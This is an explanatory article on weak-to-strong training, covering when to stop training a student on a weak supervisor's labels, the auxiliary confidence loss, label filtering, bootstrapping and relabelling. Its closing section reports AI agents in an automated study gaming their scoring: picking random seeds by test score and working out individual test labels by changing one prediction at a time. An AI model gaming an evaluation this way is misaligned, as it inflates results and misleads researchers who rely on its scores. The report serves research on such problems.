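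Loss and accuracy can diverge because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on 70 of 100 yes-or-no items and 0.4 on the other 30. Its accuracy is 70% and its average loss is 0.52. A later checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97 on 78 items and 0.05 on the other 22. Its accuracy is higher, at 78%, but so is its average loss, at 0.68, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

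Soft weak labels can also penalize a student for being confident in correct answers. If the correct answer to an item is yes but the supervisor gives it a probability of only 0.3, a student that copies this probability has a loss of 0.61. A student that gives yes a probability of 0.55 has a loss of 0.74, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 1.64. The loss on weak labels can therefore rise because the student is becoming more confident in correct answers, or keep falling because it is copying mistakes. An experimenter who stops at the lowest loss could stop too early or too late.

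The teachers in this study were much stronger than the students, so its results provide little evidence about when a student starts to copy a weak supervisor. They do show that a rise in held-out loss is not enough reason to stop. The researchers instead tested each checkpoint on the task itself, which required known answers. Even with 3,000 questions, neighbouring checkpoints often differed by less than their margins of error, and the paper calls reliable selection on a small testing budget an open question.

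### Learning-rate schedules

A long run cut short differs from a run planned to be short mainly because of the learning-rate schedule. A common schedule raises the rate briefly at the start, then lowers it along a cosine curve that ends at the last planned step. Stopping such a run early skips the final small updates, during which the weights settle.

The HotpotQA runs show how much the planned length can matter. They used the same data in each epoch, with 46 steps per epoch when there was one demonstration per question, but the researchers planned them for three, five or seven epochs. The second and third columns below are calculated from the schedule, assuming that the learning rate ends at zero:

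| Planned epochs | Learning rate after epoch 3, as a share of its peak | Equivalent steps at the peak rate by then | Success after epoch 3 | Best success in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 69 | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 38% | 103 | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| 7 | 66% | 115 | 51.7% | 52.1% |

After three epochs, all three students had seen the same demonstrations the same number of times, but the student in the longest run had trained at a much higher average learning rate. It scored 2 points higher than the student in the shortest run. However, the scores have margins of error of about 1.8 points either way, and the order was different with four demonstrations per question (52.3%, 53.4% and 52.1%). The schedule clearly affects training, but these results don't show that planning a longer run always gives a better student after three epochs.

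Extra movement of a weak-to-strong student's weights could be harmful because it may include more copying of the supervisor's errors. If a pilot planned for 2,000 steps is best at step 500, the experimenter can keep that checkpoint, or repeat the run with the same 2,000-step schedule and stop at step 500. A new run planned for 500 steps would follow a different learning-rate schedule and produce a different student, which might be better or worse and needs its own test. A constant learning rate avoids this dependence on planned length, but its checkpoints may be noisier because the updates never become small.

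### A procedure

The following order uses cheap signals to narrow the choice and saves correct labels for the final comparison.

1. Set aside a large pool of inputs that the student will not train on, and have the supervisor label them. Obtain correct labels for a random sample, including hard items, and use them to estimate the supervisor's accuracy.
2. Fix the planned length and the learning-rate schedule. Save checkpoints from the first few steps onwards, and let the run finish.
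3. Record every checkpoint's answers on the pool. Plot its agreement with the supervisor and the number of answers that change over equal numbers of steps.
4. Pick three or four candidates that are far apart. Good ones are the checkpoint with the highest weak-label accuracy, the first minimum in prediction changes if there is one, and a checkpoint much earlier than both. Include the student before fine-tuning, with a few correct examples in its prompt.
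5. Find the pool items on which the candidates disagree, and obtain correct labels for a random selection of them. Keep the candidate that is right most often. If the result is too close to call and the labelled items include few hard ones, prefer the earlier checkpoint, because easy items understate the damage from copying.
6. Measure the chosen checkpoint on correct labels that played no part in the choice.
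7. Repeat the comparison after any change to the supervisor, the student, the amount of data or the schedule.

Without correct labels, the experimenter can follow steps 2 and 3 but can't confirm the choice. Choosing the checkpoint by weak-label accuracy is reasonable if there is good evidence that the errors are close to random, for example because they come from a known fault in data entry. Otherwise, a fixed training budget taken from a similar task with known answers is probably safer, since weak-label accuracy may be highest at the checkpoint that has copied the most errors.

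Some signs suggest that the chosen checkpoint is too early or too late:

| Observation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on correct labels is still rising at the next checkpoint | Too early |
| The student often disagrees with the supervisor on easy items where the supervisor is reliable | Too early |
| The best checkpoint falls while the learning rate is still rising at the start of the run | The peak rate may be too high, so try a lower one before stopping there |
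| Most recent switches to the supervisor's answer are mistakes | Too late |
| Weak-label accuracy rises on new items while accuracy on correct labels falls | Too late, because the student is copying systematic errors |
| Agreement with weak labels rises on training items but not on new ones | The student is memorizing, which may or may not have lowered its accuracy |
| Held-out loss rises | Unclear until someone checks accuracy |

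## Combining early stopping with other protections

An experimenter who can't identify the best checkpoint may be able to train the student so that its accuracy stays level after the peak, which makes the last checkpoint nearly as good as the best one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that theories of weak-to-strong training usually treat early stopping and stronger regularization (anything that restrains what the student learns) as separate ways to beat the supervisor. In experiments, the best evidence for reducing the late decline in accuracy is for a loss term that lets the student keep its own answers. Most other protections either didn't help or have been judged only by the student's final scores.

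A protection can also bring the best and last checkpoints closer together by making the best one worse. Suppose the student in the two-component example trains with a penalty on large weights, which pulls each component back towards zero with strength 0.18. It then learns at most 85% of the true component and 36% of the false one:

| | Lowest error | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0185 | 0.25 |
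| Penalty of 0.18 | 0.040 | 0.055 |

The penalty removes most of the late decline, but it also doubles the lowest error. For a student that trains to the end, a penalty strength of 0.18 is close to the best possible. With a strength of 0.01 the final error is 0.21, and with a strength of 1 it is 0.25, no better than the supervisor's. The experimenter has to choose a penalty strength instead of a stopping time, and either choice requires correct labels.

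### General regularizers

Burns and colleagues tried many standard ways of restraining a model, and none significantly improved on ordinary fine-tuning:

- stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- LoRA, which limits each layer to a low-rank update, at several ranks
- a loss function designed for noisy labels
- a running average of the weights over the course of training
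- training a new output layer first and the whole network afterwards

Adding random noise to the weak labels made the student reproduce the supervisor's labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not make it more accurate. Reducing copying is evidently not enough if the student also learns less of what the supervisor gets right.

These were preliminary experiments, and the researchers say better tuning might change the results. They don't report how accuracy changed during training for these methods, so some could have reduced the later decline in accuracy while also lowering its peak.

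General regularizers may fail here because a systematic error can be simple. For example, a small change to a student's weights is enough to make it favour answers that repeat words from the question, and a low-rank update can easily make that change. Other studies have found that LoRA resists label noise, but this is more relevant to random errors.

Burns and colleagues add that their students were already bad at imitating weak labels, so regularization could matter more for students that can fit those labels well. The negative results are therefore weak evidence about students that are good at predicting their human supervisors.

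### The auxiliary confidence loss

The method that worked best on Burns and colleagues' language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers even when they contradict the supervisor. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the student's probability of yes and q the supervisor's. Let h be the student's current answer as a hard label: 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

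(1 − α) × CE(p, q) + α × CE(p, h)

where CE is cross-entropy. This is the same as ordinary training on a mixed label, (1 − α)q + αh. The weight α rises steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the correct answer is yes, but the supervisor gives yes a probability of only 0.2. The student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5:

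| α | Mixed label | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Pushes it towards no |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | Pushes it towards no, less strongly |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Makes it less confident in yes |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | None |

Once α is above 0.5, the mixed label always favors the student's answer, so the weak label for an item can't overturn the student's answer to that item, though training on other items still can. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence at the start, when the student is more likely to be learning what the supervisor gets right. Like early stopping, the loss limits the influence of weak labels later in training, but it does so gradually.

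The same arithmetic also preserves the student's mistakes. If the correct answer in the example were no, the supervisor would be right, but the mixed label would still keep the student at yes. The loss helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. That is likely when the student is much stronger than the supervisor, and less likely when the two are closely matched. Zhong and colleagues' remedy for distillation overshoot is more selective, but it requires knowing which of the student's attempts succeeded.

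With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. For large weak-strong gaps, it also reduced the advantage of stopping on true labels over stopping on weak labels from about 15 points of PGR to about 5.

That drop suggests a flatter decline, although the comparison is between two stopping rules, not between the best and last checkpoints. Some of the remaining 5 points may also come from luck in choosing the best checkpoint. The gain in the most extreme pair, about 55 points, is much larger than the 15 points from better timing, so most of it probably came from a higher peak.

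Other measurements point to less copying. The loss lowered agreement between student and supervisor mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with its supervisor less often than it answered correctly. On yes-or-no questions, this can happen only if the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

The loss may not combine well with stopping on weak labels, because it encourages the student to disagree with the supervisor, while the stopping rule keeps the checkpoint that agrees most. If agreement peaks while α is still small, the rule could select a checkpoint that the loss has barely affected. An experimenter who uses both should include a later checkpoint among the candidates.

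### When the confidence loss is unreliable

The threshold depends on an assumption about how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes, which suited their balanced datasets. Without a rule like this, a student that drifts towards yes could start to reinforce that answer on every question. This balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few.

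On unbalanced data, the same rule creates errors. If 24 of 30 questions have the answer yes, a threshold that puts 15 on each side gives at least 9 of those 24 a hard label of no, even if the student ranks every question correctly. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions, but a supervisor that predicts no too often would pass on that bias.

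The balancing is practical only for classification with few classes. For tasks where the student writes text, Burns and colleagues suggest a variant that needs no balancing across the batch. Its target is proportional to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. In preliminary tests, the variant beat ordinary fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main version.

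EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with its smaller pair of open models, in runs that already used early stopping based on weak labels. The loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). Since 16 wins out of 21 would be unlikely by chance, the shortfalls on the other five datasets must have tended to be larger than the gains. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly this combination of model sizes. Two related losses, one of which skipped items on which the student was already confident, were not convincingly better than cross-entropy either.

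A student can also be most confident on the items where it needs the least protection. Liu and colleagues studied supervisors that rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. After training on weak labels, nearly all the items the student was most confident about came from the majority group, where the cue matches the correct label, and the student and supervisor were almost always right about them. Reinforcing those answers does little to correct the supervisor's mistakes on the minority group.

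The loss also helped little when every prompt contained the supervisor's verdict.

### Cleaner labels and harder questions

Another approach is to remove the wrong labels before the student learns them. Shi and colleagues did this in two stages for mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and Deepseek 7B Chat supervised Deepseek 67B.

In the first stage, the supervisor answers each question ten times, writing out its reasoning. Its most common answer becomes the label, and the share of attempts that produced this answer is its confidence. The student trains only on questions where the confidence is above a threshold. In the second stage, this student answers the discarded questions, and the method keeps the ones it answers consistently. A fresh copy of the original strong model then trains on both sets.

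The table gives PGR on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems:

| Student and benchmark | Ordinary training | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 7.2% | 98.6% | 120.5% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 36.2% | 112.8% | 121.3% |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 51.4% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Deepseek, MATH | 65.9% | 119.5% | 126.8% |

The first stage accounts for most of the improvement. On MATH, which has 500 test questions, Deepseek's 7-point gain from the second stage amounts to three more correct answers. The scores above 100% show that the ceiling in these experiments was not a true upper limit.

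The second stage exists because filtering alone removes useful questions. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student's accuracy rose with the threshold at first, then fell because the training set had too few of the hard problems that appear in the test.

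Putting the discarded questions back helps only if their new labels are good. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding all the student's answers without checking their consistency left accuracy unchanged at one threshold and lowered it by 0.5 to 1.2 points at the other three. Keeping only the consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

The main results use the threshold that scored best on the test questions, so the correct labels guided this choice too. The choice made little difference for Llama 3 on GSM8K, where accuracy after the second stage ranged only from 80.7% to 81.5% across the four thresholds, compared with 75.2% for ordinary training. But Shi and colleagues say that the best thresholds varied significantly between tasks, and they leave automatic selection to future work.

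It's unclear whether the method makes the stopping time less important. Every run lasted two epochs, and Shi and colleagues compare final scores, so cleaner labels could have prevented a late decline or raised accuracy throughout. Filtering also leaves fewer questions, and so fewer training steps in two epochs, which could account for some of the first stage's gain. But the second stage lengthens the run again without losing accuracy, which suggests that the shorter training was not the main cause.

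Consistency is also a poor test for systematic errors. A supervisor that handles a type of problem incorrectly may give the same wrong answer every time, and the filter will keep it. The remaining labels contain fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be the easiest for the student to learn, so early stopping could still be worthwhile after filtering.

Filtering by confidence has not worked as well elsewhere. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of items in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. EleutherAI removed the roughly 10% of items where a simple classifier built on the student's internal features disagreed most with the weak label, and got worse results than with ordinary training. *Trust Functions* (2026) also uses internal activations, but trains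 a network on them to judge which weak labels are correct. It aims to select labels more reliably than methods based on a model's outputs.

### Relabelling and intermediate models

EleutherAI tried to limit the harm from copying by having the trained student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. If the first student is right on 80% of items and its supervisor on 70%, a second student that copies everything should still be right on about 80%. Two rounds of relabeling did not consistently improve on the first student. But those students already used early stopping based on weak labels, so there may have been little late drop in accuracy left to prevent. The method might be more useful as a safeguard in longer runs.

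Burns and colleagues tried to avoid large gaps between supervisor and student. In their bootstrapping method, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for a still larger one. They used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. When the gap is small, accuracy usually keeps rising until training ends, so the choice of when to stop should matter less at each step.

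Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling, where large gaps between supervisor and student had produced an early decline. Smaller steps between supervisor and student are therefore not a general substitute for stopping early. Mistakes that one student copies also become part of the labels for the next.

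Correct labels, if available, may reverse some of the damage from copying. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels, froze them and trained a new linear output layer on correct labels. These students averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of output layer on a model without fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. They did noticeably better than students trained only on weak labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had evidently improved the students' internal features for the real task, even though their answers did not fully reflect this.

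### Methods found by AI agents

Anthropic's automated study of April 2026 compared training methods tuned by people with methods found by AI agents. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chatbot preferences, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

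The four methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting the student's own judgements without a supervisor, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Early stopping was not among them, so the result doesn't show how the agents' methods compare with a well-timed stop.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Three of them use training time in a way that matters here:

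- The method that scored 0.93 makes one pass over a selection of weakly labelled items. It then adjusts the student without weak labels, rewarding answers that are confident and stay the same when the two replies swap places. After the first pass, the weak labels no longer push the student towards the supervisor's mistakes.
- A method that scored 0.68 trains for two epochs on the half of the items about which the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all items at half the learning rate. The lower rate limits how far the doubtful labels can move the student.
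- The method that scored 0.62 measures how much the loss on each item falls between its first and last appearance in a trial run. It treats items with a small fall as noise and makes their labels less certain. A systematic error can be easy to learn, so this check might leave it in place.

All three methods fix the order of training in advance, and none is described as comparing checkpoints from a single run. Wen and colleagues report final scores without the corresponding training curves. The first method's single pass looks like a built-in early stop, but the method also combines 16 separately trained students and selects its data carefully, so nobody can tell from its score how much the single pass contributed.

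True labels guided the search even though the agents could not see them. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got back a PGR calculated from the correct answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set. An agent could use the score to choose the number of epochs, the random seed or the version of the student to keep, which is much like early stopping on true labels. In an extreme case, one agent trained with many random seeds, kept the student with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

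Selection of this kind probably inflated the 0.97, but it can't explain the whole result. Wen and colleagues applied the best method to two other tasks, retuning its settings but keeping its design. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second method they tried reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on what the student could already judge without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

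Anthropic also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, but the improvement was half a point, within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the method, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the student's own prior judgements. On the production data, those judgements were too weak to correct much. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-token choice between two replies, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better.

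In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used automated researchers to reduce ten other alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents could again measure their progress on public benchmarks. When a supervisor's labels are the only guide to the right answer, agents have no such measure for choosing a training method or a checkpoint.
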